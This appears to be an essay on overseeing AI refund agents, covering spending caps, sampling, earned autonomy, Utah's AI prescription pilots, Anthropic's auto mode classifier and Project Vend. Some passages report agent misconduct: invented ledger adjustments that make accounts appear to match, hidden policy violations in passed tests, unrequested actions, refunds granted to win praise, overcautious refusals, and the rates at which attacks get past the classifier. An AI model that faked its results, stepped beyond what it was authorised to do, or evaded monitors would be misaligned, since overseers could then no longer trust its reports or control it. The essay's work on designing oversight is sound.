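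When refunds reach the cap, the software should stop paying and call an employee. This review costs little compared with the losses it can prevent, because the employee examines one pattern instead of thousands of refunds. Suppose the employee needs two hours, or $50 of labor, to find out why the total is high, and an undetected fault would cause the agent to overpay another $8,000 before it reached the next day's cap. If the employee finds real faults 80% of the time, the review saves more than it costs on average whenever the chance of a fault is above about 0.8%. Counting only labor costs, the shop could therefore accept 99 false alarms for every real fault.

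Each false alarm also delays customers' refunds. The shop can reduce false alarms by basing the cap on refunds from the same week last year, which allows for returns after Christmas. A cap on a shorter period limits the loss further but causes more false alarms, because hourly refund totals vary proportionally more than daily totals.

IMDA describes a cap of this kind at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Payroll suits this method because the company knows almost exactly what it should pay. A refund total is harder to predict, so a shop needs a wider margin and will catch fewer improper refunds.

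A cap on value also misses some errors. An error that adds 5% to refunds costs the shop about $19,400 a month, but the total on a typical day stays well below the $16,000 cap. If a broken warehouse scanner makes the agent refuse valid claims, the daily total goes down. The shop also needs a minimum for the daily total, or a cap on the number of refusals, to detect this.

### Knight Capital

The best-documented precedent comes from stock trading. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software fault. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the cause of the fault in its 2013 order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

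Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Before August 1, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A signal meant for the new code switched that function on. It had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the originals.

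The router produced more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, from 212 small customer orders. The average trade was for about 100 shares. A reviewer who checked only unusually large orders would probably have had no reason to stop most of these trades.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to combine a threshold for individual orders with an aggregate cap. They must be able to stop orders that are the wrong size or price, or that look like duplicates, and they must prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total.

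Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the router. Staff had to watch the firm's main monitoring tool because it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. The tool also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. An internal system had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the opening, but Knight did not act on them that day, according to the SEC's announcement of the charges.

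A shop's refund cap has to be built into the payment system so that it blocks the next refund, because a number on a dashboard would not stop it. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the agent off before anyone understands the fault. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was running and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the problem to them.

The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Similarly, a shop that allowed only one payment per approved claim would stop the double refunds at the first customer, long before they reached any cap.

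The comparison exaggerates the urgency for a small business. Knight lost around $10 million a minute, while the shop's double payments cost $13,000 a day. An employee who checks the total each evening could catch the double payments in time. A marketplace that pays millions of refunds a day is closer to Knight's position.

### Letting an agent grant but not refuse

The formula also partly supports the narrower rule that an agent may grant a request but only a person may refuse one, because an agent may well be wrong more often when it wants to reject a claim than when it pays one. Suppose the shop's agent wants to refuse 500 claims a month for $40 each, and 20% of those refusals are wrong. At that error rate the threshold falls to $25, so all the refusals are worth reviewing even though a $40 payment is not. Reviewing them costs the shop $2,000 a month and saves honest customers $3,200.

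The company has to define a refusal by its effect. An agent that is not allowed to refuse a claim can still keep asking for more photographs until the customer gives up, or offer store credit instead of cash, or $10 instead of $40. All of these should count as refusals, and so should taking back an earlier refund. IMDA warns that agents can conflict, as when a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a second agent blocks those above a certain amount. Under the asymmetric rule, the second agent could only pass those claims to a person.

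Fraud is hard for the rule to handle because human reviewers see only the claims that the agent tries to refuse. Those may come from honest customers or clumsy cheats, but anyone who can satisfy the agent gets paid without review. Suppose a group discovers a style of edited photograph that the agent accepts, and sends 2,000 false claims over a month. The shop loses $80,000, and its reviewers see none of the claims. The fraud adds about $2,700 a day, which could keep the total just under the $16,000 cap.

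The rule that the agent may always grant a claim can still work if the shop adds safeguards. The shop can limit what any card or address receives automatically, and have employees check a sample of the grants. It can also send the first claim from a new account to a person, although new customers with genuine claims will then wait longer than existing ones. Without such safeguards, anyone who studies the agent for long enough could learn to exploit the rule.

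The rule that only a person may refuse an applicant works less well when money is scarce. Suppose a city hardship fund has $100,000, enough for 200 grants of $500, and 300 eligible households apply along with some ineligible ones. If an agent pays applicants in the order they arrive and 10% of its grants go to ineligible households, 20 eligible households get nothing as a result. The rule does not protect them, because the fund ran out without the agent refusing them.

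The asymmetry assumes that whoever pays can absorb a mistaken grant. A large retailer usually can, but when a fund is fixed, each wrongful grant takes money from another applicant. The city should therefore review grants as carefully as refusals. It could set a closing date, have the agent prepare the files, and have people decide who receives the money. If some families cannot wait, it could pay the most urgent claims early and keep a reserve for people the agent missed.

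An aggregate cap can create the same problem on a small scale. Once the shop's agent has paid $16,000 in refunds, it cannot pay more until an employee lifts the cap, so a false claim paid in the morning may leave an honest customer waiting until the next day for a $40 refund.

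## The case for letting agents decide and checking afterwards

A threshold still makes a customer with a valid $600 claim wait for an employee. Some people would let the agent pay that claim at once and have employees check a sample of its decisions later. Others would have a second AI system check every payment before it is made. Both groups think that having employees approve payments one at a time wastes their attention. So far, the evidence for this is better in programming than in refunds.

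### Being able to step in

Programmers who use Claude Code approve fewer of its steps individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. The study describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", as quoted in the online notebook jc-aiwiki.

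That may suit a programmer who watches the agent work for twenty minutes, but a refund agent can finish a case in seconds with nobody watching. The numbers also don't show whether people interrupted in time, and users who stay for 750 sessions may be more skilled than those who leave. A shop needs more specific ways to step in, such as a hold on payments, a switch that stops the agent, and regular checks of what it has already done.

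*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from a similar premise, that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends relaxing approval requirements as data on an agent's performance justify it. But it keeps approval checkpoints for risky or irreversible actions, so it gives little support to dropping approval altogether.

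### Freedom that an agent earns and can lose

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels of autonomy. An agent starts at the first level, where it drafts actions that never take effect. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, the agent acts while a person checks a sample, and at the fourth it acts freely and people audit the results later. Each skill has its own level, so a shop's agent could pay refunds for late deliveries by itself but only draft reversals. Software may lower a level after a serious decline, but only a person may raise one.

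Someone still has to decide when the agent is ready. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes using a correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. A skill can be promoted when its rate is low and a person authorizes the promotion. If the rate later rises above a set limit, or the agent meets cases too different from earlier ones, the software automatically demotes the skill.

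A correction rate counts only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose two agents each get 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If one agent's reviewer catches 80% of the errors and the other's catches 13.6%, their correction rates are 8% and about 1.4%. The second agent appears to make about a sixth as many mistakes, so it is given more autonomy first. A shop therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can learn much about an agent from its correction rate.

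A good record can also go out of date. *Soei* (2026) proposes demoting a coding agent if a model upgrade makes its results worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority may stop being appropriate even if the agent has not changed. If fraudsters learn in June how to edit photographs that the agent accepts, its excellent record from March is no longer much evidence of how well it will perform. The shop should go back to heavier checking after an upgrade, a change of returns policy or a new kind of fraud. A frequently updated agent could therefore spend much of its time under heavier checking.

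### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying an unusually explicit version of this approach in medicine. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

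| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot runs for 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), so at most about 40 weeks are left for sampling unless the pilot is extended.

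The first stage can identify a bad system but can't establish that a system is safe. Suppose each of the 100 patients gets one prescription. A system that truly agrees with physicians 90% of the time has only a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements by luck, and one that truly agrees 92% of the time has an 18% chance. Rare harm is harder to detect. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 100 patients, and still an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. If no harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate of harm is probably below 3/*n*, so seeing none in 100 patients is consistent with a rate as high as 3%.

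The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The system would meet Nolla's 95% standard only on the second count. The second review could only raise the rate, because it excluded cases the first physician had accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

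The physicians disagreed more with the AI's refusals, calling 31% of the cases it declined to renew "overly cautious". Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might be right, but a company that loosens its system because of reviews should start a new record for the looser version.

Doctronic has been slow to withdraw its physicians from review. The plan was for them to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the program in April 2026. A practitioner was still authorizing every request in November, according to Tanner (2026), *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

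Later that month Utah's AI office posted a draft law that would not count sampling or after-the-fact checks as "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft also excludes arrangements in which the AI's output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, which would rule out a hold like the one some shops might use for refunds. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements with the state. Utah seems willing to experiment with sampling, but doesn't treat it as equivalent to a clinician reviewing each case.

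### What a sample can find

For the shop that pays 9,700 small refunds a month, the table gives the chance that a reviewer will find at least one wrong refund in a random sample, assuming they recognize any error they see.

| Wrong refunds in the month | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 970 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 (5%) | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 97 (1%) | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
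| 10 (about 0.1%) | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

A monthly sample of 300 refunds will usually detect a mistake that affects one refund in a hundred. At $4 a review, it costs $1,200 a month, compared with $38,800 to review every small refund. However, it will usually miss a problem that affects only ten customers. If reviewers recognize only 13.6% of errors, the 95% chance of detection in the second row also falls to about 34%.

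Finding one error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If 6 of the 300 refunds are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3%. Under the earlier formula, the threshold would be roughly $550 at the lower rate and $115 at the higher one. A shop that adjusts its threshold every month based on a sample this size will mostly be reacting to chance.

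When a fault affects every refund, the timing of the sample matters much more than its size. Suppose that on the first of the month the agent starts paying every refund twice. A reviewer who checks 300 refunds on the last day finds the fault after the shop has overpaid $388,000. A reviewer who checks ten each evening does the same amount of work but finds it on the first evening, after about $13,000 in overpayments. Utah's monthly sample could also catch a fault late, though reviewing every reported side effect would help.

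A simple random sample also includes few decisions of rare types. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly decisions are reversals, and 20 of them are wrong. A 3% sample would include about three reversals, and the chance that all three are correct is about even. The shop would do better to review every reversal and sample a smaller share of the refunds.

Even a good sample does little for customers outside it. If 97 refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 will see about three of them. If those three share a cause, the shop can search its records for the rest and correct them, which supporters of sampling rightly consider a major advantage over fixing complaints one by one. If the mistakes are unrelated, the other 94 remain uncorrected. A shop can absorb 94 overpayments of $40, but it is much less fair to leave 94 customers without refunds they were wrongly refused. Sampling alone therefore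 seems adequate for small approved refunds but not for refusals.

### Letting a second AI system approve

Machine review avoids some of these problems because a machine can check every action before it takes effect. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of checks that starts with fixed rules. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits inside the user's project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Auto mode ignores any rule the user previously set that is broad enough to let the agent run any program.

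Most other actions go to a classifier, a Claude model that allows or blocks them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it goes over the same information again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow it. It mainly checks whether the user authorized this particular action. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" has not authorized the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

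The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to approve an action. The classifier also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, since they may contain hidden instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

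The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or do them personally. When the classifier blocks something else, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops the process. A shop copying this design would also need to count blocks across customers, because an agent that handles each refund in a separate session could be blocked once in every session and never reach either limit.

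Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 real actions inside Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Same version | 52 real actions that exceeded what users wanted | Missed 17% |
| Same version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Before and after improvements, published August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% |

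The 17% figure is probably the most relevant for honest mistakes, but it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 7% figure comes from deliberately difficult attacks, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate in ordinary use.

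With the quick judgment alone, the early version blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. Reasoning about the blocked actions in a second look cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At those rates, out of 10,000 harmless refund requests, the quick judgment would wrongly stop about 850 and the full process about 40. A shop with enough employees might prefer to skip the second look and have them review everything the quick judgment blocks.

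The case for machine review requires only that the machine do better than the people it replaces. In Anthropic's controlled comparison with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89% of dangerous commands and the testers stopped 13.6%. In a separate evaluation in July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, in some cases to commit financial fraud. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models almost never succeeded without auto mode either, so the OpenAI result is the better evidence that a machine reviewer helps.

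In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Cursor, a programming tool, also uses a classifier to review actions according to what is at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

These results apply only partly to refunds. Auto mode mostly looks for actions that nobody authorized, but a refund agent is authorized to pay refunds. The agent's typical mistake is to pay a false claim, such as one for a lamp that never broke. A reviewer can't detect this without seeing the photograph and the delivery record, which are the kind of material that Anthropic hides from its classifier. Showing the reviewer the customer's email also lets a fraudster try to manipulate the reviewer. As a compromise, the shop could let the reviewer read its own records directly but not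 the customer's words, though the reviewer would then miss anything that only the customer knows.

### The shopkeeper and the chief executive

Anthropic has tried having one AI agent supervise another's spending. Its *Project Vend* (December 18, 2025) describes the second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs in which a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

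Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash also denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though the shop gave up all of the revenue in both cases. Someone who looked only at discounts would have thought Cash was a strict supervisor, but much of the generosity had shifted to refunds and credits.

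The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. It gives more credit to better tools and to instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The company had also upgraded the models and changed other parts of the setup, so nobody can isolate Cash's effect. Anthropic also did not publish a judgment of which refunds customers deserved, so the 90% approval rate does not show what share of errors Cash caught.

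The experiment is still a useful warning against treating approval as just an extra step. Cash and Claudius talked freely in a shared chat channel, sometimes all night, and drifted into exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, never reads the agent's arguments. Cash also missed a plain legal problem. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large amount of onions in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

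These were 2025 models, and colleagues were trying to trick them for fun. Newer models might well supervise a shop better. Anthropic also never gave Claudius direct access to a payment system for its purchases, so a person still checked them. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when agents make the final decision on all of a shop's spending.

### Why two models may make the same mistake

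Anthropic notes that Cash unsurprisingly shared many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same underlying model. The company suspects that many of their problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions the way a friend would. A sad story that persuades the agent to refund an undeserving customer may also persuade a reviewer with the same training.

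The share of requests that end in a wrong refund is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on those errors. Suppose the agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 requests and the reviewer typically misses 17% of mistakes. If those misses are unrelated to the cause of the agent's mistakes, 34 mistakes get through. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a weakness the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those, then 100 get through along with 17 of the others, for a total of 117. The reviewer's published miss rate could be accurate and still mislead the shop if the test used a different kind of mistake.

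Using a model from another company to review the agent's decisions should help with weaknesses that come from training. It will help less if both models read the same forged photograph or follow the same faulty returns policy. A human reviewer would often miss these problems too. To catch them, a reviewer needs different evidence, such as the courier's own record of the delivery. The limit of one payment per claim is enough to prevent double refunds without a second model.

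A shop can measure how often its agent and machine reviewer make the same mistakes by having employees carefully check a random sample of the refunds that both approved. The shop then compares the number of errors the employees find with the number predicted from the reviewer's test results. If they find three times as many as predicted, the two systems are probably missing the same errors. Machine review therefore still needs people to check a sample of cases, including some that nothing has flagged.

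### The facts in dispute

People who want approval for every refund, only for those above a threshold, or only checks on a sample may share similar values but disagree about how often agents err and whether those errors compound. Checking a weekly sample works much better if a wrong refund remains an isolated error than if the agent uses it to "correct" other accounts before anyone reviews it.

People also disagree about how many mistakes reviewers catch. Low catch rates weaken the case for prior approval, but they also make an agent's record a less reliable basis for giving it more freedom. Reversibility matters most to people who would check afterwards, since finding a wrongful payment is less useful if the shop can no longer recover the money. Another disagreement is over who is responsible for losses. If a sample shows that the agent wrongly refused dozens of customers last month, somebody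 has to be responsible for finding and paying any others outside the sample.

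## How often agents err and how errors compound in self-correcting loops

No published test measures the error rate of a typical refund agent. The closest evidence comes from tests of bookkeeping and customer service. In both, the best models still fail many of the harder tasks and often get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

A wrong refund for a lamp costs the shop $40. If the agent then treats the refund as proof that the lamp came back, the stock record is wrong too, and so is the next decision that relies on it.

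### Keeping a company's books

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 tasks involved in closing the monthly books at ten fictional companies, such as matching a ledger against its supporting records. Accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and another AI model graded the answers. In the July 2026 results, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

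The number of completely correct answers matters more than the share of criteria met, because a set of books that meets only half the criteria may not be usable at all. Each model tried each of the 160 tasks eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol got 2.6% of the tasks, or about four, fully right on all eight attempts, and no model did better. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% fully right at least once. For 93 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer on any attempt.

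These tasks are deliberately hard. The researchers kept only fictional companies whose tasks three earlier models had failed, and they left out any task that required the agent to consult a person. An agent that processes routine invoices may do much better, especially if it can ask a colleague what an unclear invoice is for.

Newer models also score higher. *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboards published by the test's maker, Mercor, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores can't be compared directly with July's, which were about 15 points lower, because the test has changed. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, it now has 100 tasks, and the score averages four attempts instead of three. The best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

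The mistakes are hard to catch with simple software checks. Benchek and colleagues had an AI judge classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models. The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them, and none of the failures came from misusing a software tool. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that required a donor's written authorization, because it mistook a program director's report for that authorization. In seven other attempts, a model worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it.

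An agent's error rate also varies widely with the task. In 2026, DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on accounting tasks. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that a model could score 92% at choosing the right account for a bank charge but only 30% to 40% at writing a complete journal entry with exact debits and credits. The models are now out of date, and DualEntry has an interest in the results because it sells accounting software. Even so, a gap that large suggests that a shop should measure error rates separately for refunds, refusals and reversals.

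### Refunds under a written policy

The τ-bench tests come closer to the work of a refund agent. In the airline version, an AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight. The agent talks to the customer, reads and changes a reservations database, and must follow a written policy.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reproduces the airline's cancellation rules. Anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so an agent that misreads them can cancel a ticket it shouldn't. A real airline could avoid many such mistakes by building the rules into the software.

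Compensation is harder to automate. If the airline cancels a flight, a gold member may receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger. But the rules quoted in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) allow the agent to offer one only if the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation, so an agent that volunteers a certificate to calm an angry customer breaks the policy.

To pass, the agent must leave the database in exactly the state the correct actions would have produced and tell the customer every required fact. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline test, also uses an AI judge to score policy compliance but, much like the original, gives that score no weight. An agent can therefore pass even if it invents a rule, as long as the customer ends up with the right refund.

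Agents often seem to commit violations even in tasks they pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined passes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of these concealed a violation, such as misstating the policy or breaking one of its rules. The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

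*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that tests can also count defensible decisions as errors when the policy is ambiguous. For example, it quotes one airline rule that bars anyone from modifying a basic economy flight and another that lets basic economy passengers change cabin. A shop with a vague returns policy will have the same trouble deciding which of its agent's refunds were wrong.

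The newest test in the family, τ-Banking, is much harder. It gives the agent 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them. Sierra, the company that created the tests, reported in its announcement, *τ-knowledge*, that the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try at launch in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Mercor now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 59.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 55.7%. In independent runs for Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the top model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 51.3%. Mercor's margins of error are more than eight points either way, so its ranking is unreliable, but the best agents probably still fail at least a third of these tasks.

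Sierra found that many models failed by taking the right steps and then adding an action the customer had not agreed to, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. A refund agent could make the same kind of error, for example by paying a claim and then closing the account without the customer's agreement.

Agents are also inconsistent, though their failures are less random than their average scores suggest. The table compares how often a model passed on a single attempt with how often it passed all four attempts at the same task. The last column shows how often it would pass all four if every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent.

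| Test | Model and source | One attempt | All four attempts | Expected for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5, Cao and colleagues | 79% | 58% | 39% |
| Airline | GPT-5, Cao and colleagues | 60% | 44% | 13% |
| Banking | GPT-5.5, Sierra | 37% | 21% | 2% |

The models scored higher than the last column because they passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. In retail, GPT-5 passed 92% of tasks at least once, so it failed about 8% on every attempt. It had mixed results on about a third. A shop could find many of the inconsistent cases by running the agent twice on each refund request and escalating the request if the answers differ. This would not help much with the tasks the agent always fails, because an agent that misreads a rule will often misread it the same way the second time.

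Newer models are still inconsistent on long professional tasks. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, tested models on work from investment banking, consulting and law. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. In some tasks, a model searched the company's messages for a missing detail on one attempt but never looked for it on another.

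### Errors that multiply

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Over 100 steps, its chance of success falls to about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time over 100 steps, it could make only about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

This calculation applies only when every step has to be right, though people often use it to argue that agents cannot be trusted with much of anything. If an agent handles a shop's 10,000 monthly refunds and gets 2% wrong, about 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right, and a mistake on one refund does not affect the next. The calculation does apply within a single refund, where the agent has to find the right order, read the right date and pay the right amount. It also applies to the monthly accounts, where one bad entry makes the total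 wrong.

Even there, the calculation can be too pessimistic, because an agent may notice and correct a mistake. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes the agent is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, found that accuracy can fall as a job gets longer.

One experiment gave models long lists of simple operations, such as adding a few numbers or sorting a few codes, and scored every item. As the combined length of the input and output grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 128,000, average accuracy fell by 62.8%. The accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 91% to 55%, and it finished only 17.1% of the longest documents without an error.

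The tests covered only models that anyone can download, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. The models also had to write out every answer themselves, whereas a working agent could hand the arithmetic to an ordinary program. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a current refund agent performs overall, but they are a good reason for a shop not to ask a model to process thousands of refunds in a single answer.

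### Errors that feed later decisions

Some of the errors in that experiment occurred because models read the wrong line. When Willette and colleagues removed the line numbers, accuracy on the longest sorting tasks fell by 64.3%. Models often sorted correctly but used the codes from the wrong line.

Suppose a shop's agent copies 500 approved refunds into a payment file and skips the 200th. If the file matches amounts to customers by position, each of the next 300 amounts goes to the wrong person. The total is short by only one refund, so a cap on the total would not catch the error. This is why Willette and colleagues recommend giving every record a stable ID and splitting long jobs into small batches. Their scoring somewhat exaggerates the problem because, without line numbers, it can count everything after a single omission as wrong.

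A bookkeeping mistake can do damage for much longer because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Penrose, a New York research team, ran an early test of this in 2025, called AccountingBench. Models had to close the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. The strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month, but later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

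The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, and then had trouble correcting them. As errors accumulated, the models stopped trying to fix the books, which introduced more errors.

Telling the agent to make the accounts agree can worsen this. Suppose the shop's ledger shows $400 more than its bank account because nobody recorded ten refunds. The agent can search for the refunds, or it can invent a $400 "adjustment" and report that the accounts match. The invented entry makes the books look right this month, but when someone later records the refunds, the ledger will be $400 too low. The false entry will then be hard to find because it is in a month that everyone considers closed.

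Today's models would probably do better than the 2025 ones, but the newer accounting scores don't show whether errors would still build up over a year, because APEX-Accounting uses a snapshot of each company at the end of a single month.

### Feedback that rewards the mistake

An agent can also become more likely to repeat a mistake that appears to succeed. In the usual example, a customer persuaded a customer-service agent to give a refund against company policy. The customer then posted a positive review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely to earn more praise.

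The story appears to go back to a CNBC article from March 2026. Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, retold it that month without naming the company or saying how much money it lost. A similar story on the blog of the software vendor CallSphere names a company and a loss but cites no source. In that version, customers triggered the refunds by phrasing their complaints in a certain way. The versions differ even on whose agent it was, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. It illustrates what people worry about but can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

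Amla also doesn't explain how the agent learned from the review. A model does not normally change while it answers customers. If the story is true, either the agent kept notes on earlier cases or the company used reviews to adjust the agent's instructions or training.

Suppose a shop's agent saves a note about every conversation that ends in a five-star review and reads those notes before it handles the next claim. Customers who get their $40 back often leave five stars, and customers whom the agent rightly refuses almost never do, so the notes will fill up with examples of approved refunds. If the agent follows those examples, its reviews will improve as the shop's losses grow, and a manager who judges it by the reviews will think it is doing well.

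Recovering the wrongful refunds would not stop this, because the notes would still make the agent more likely to pay. The shop has to change what the agent learns from. For instance, it could save only cases in which an employee has checked the decision against the policy, including correct refusals.

### Why more passes may not help

A company may hope to reduce errors by putting the agent in a self-correcting loop, where it checks and changes its own earlier output, then builds on the result. The agent can introduce errors into correct records as well as fix wrong ones. After enough passes, it introduces errors about as fast as it fixes them, so the number of errors levels off.

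A simple model illustrates this. Let *x* be the share of records that are wrong. On each pass, the agent fixes a share *d* of the wrong records and spoils a share *w* of the sound ones. The share that is wrong after the pass is

(1 − *d*) × *x* + *w* × (1 − *x*)

The first term is the errors the agent failed to fix, and the second is the errors it has just introduced. The share stops changing when the agent spoils as many records as it fixes, which happens when *d* × *x* = *w* × (1 − *x*). Solving for *x* gives

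long-run share wrong = *w* ÷ (*d* + *w*)

With invented values of *d* = 10% and *w* = 2%, the long-run share is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17%. The starting share affects only how long the records take to reach that level.

| Passes | Records that start 2% wrong | Records that start 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 29.0% |
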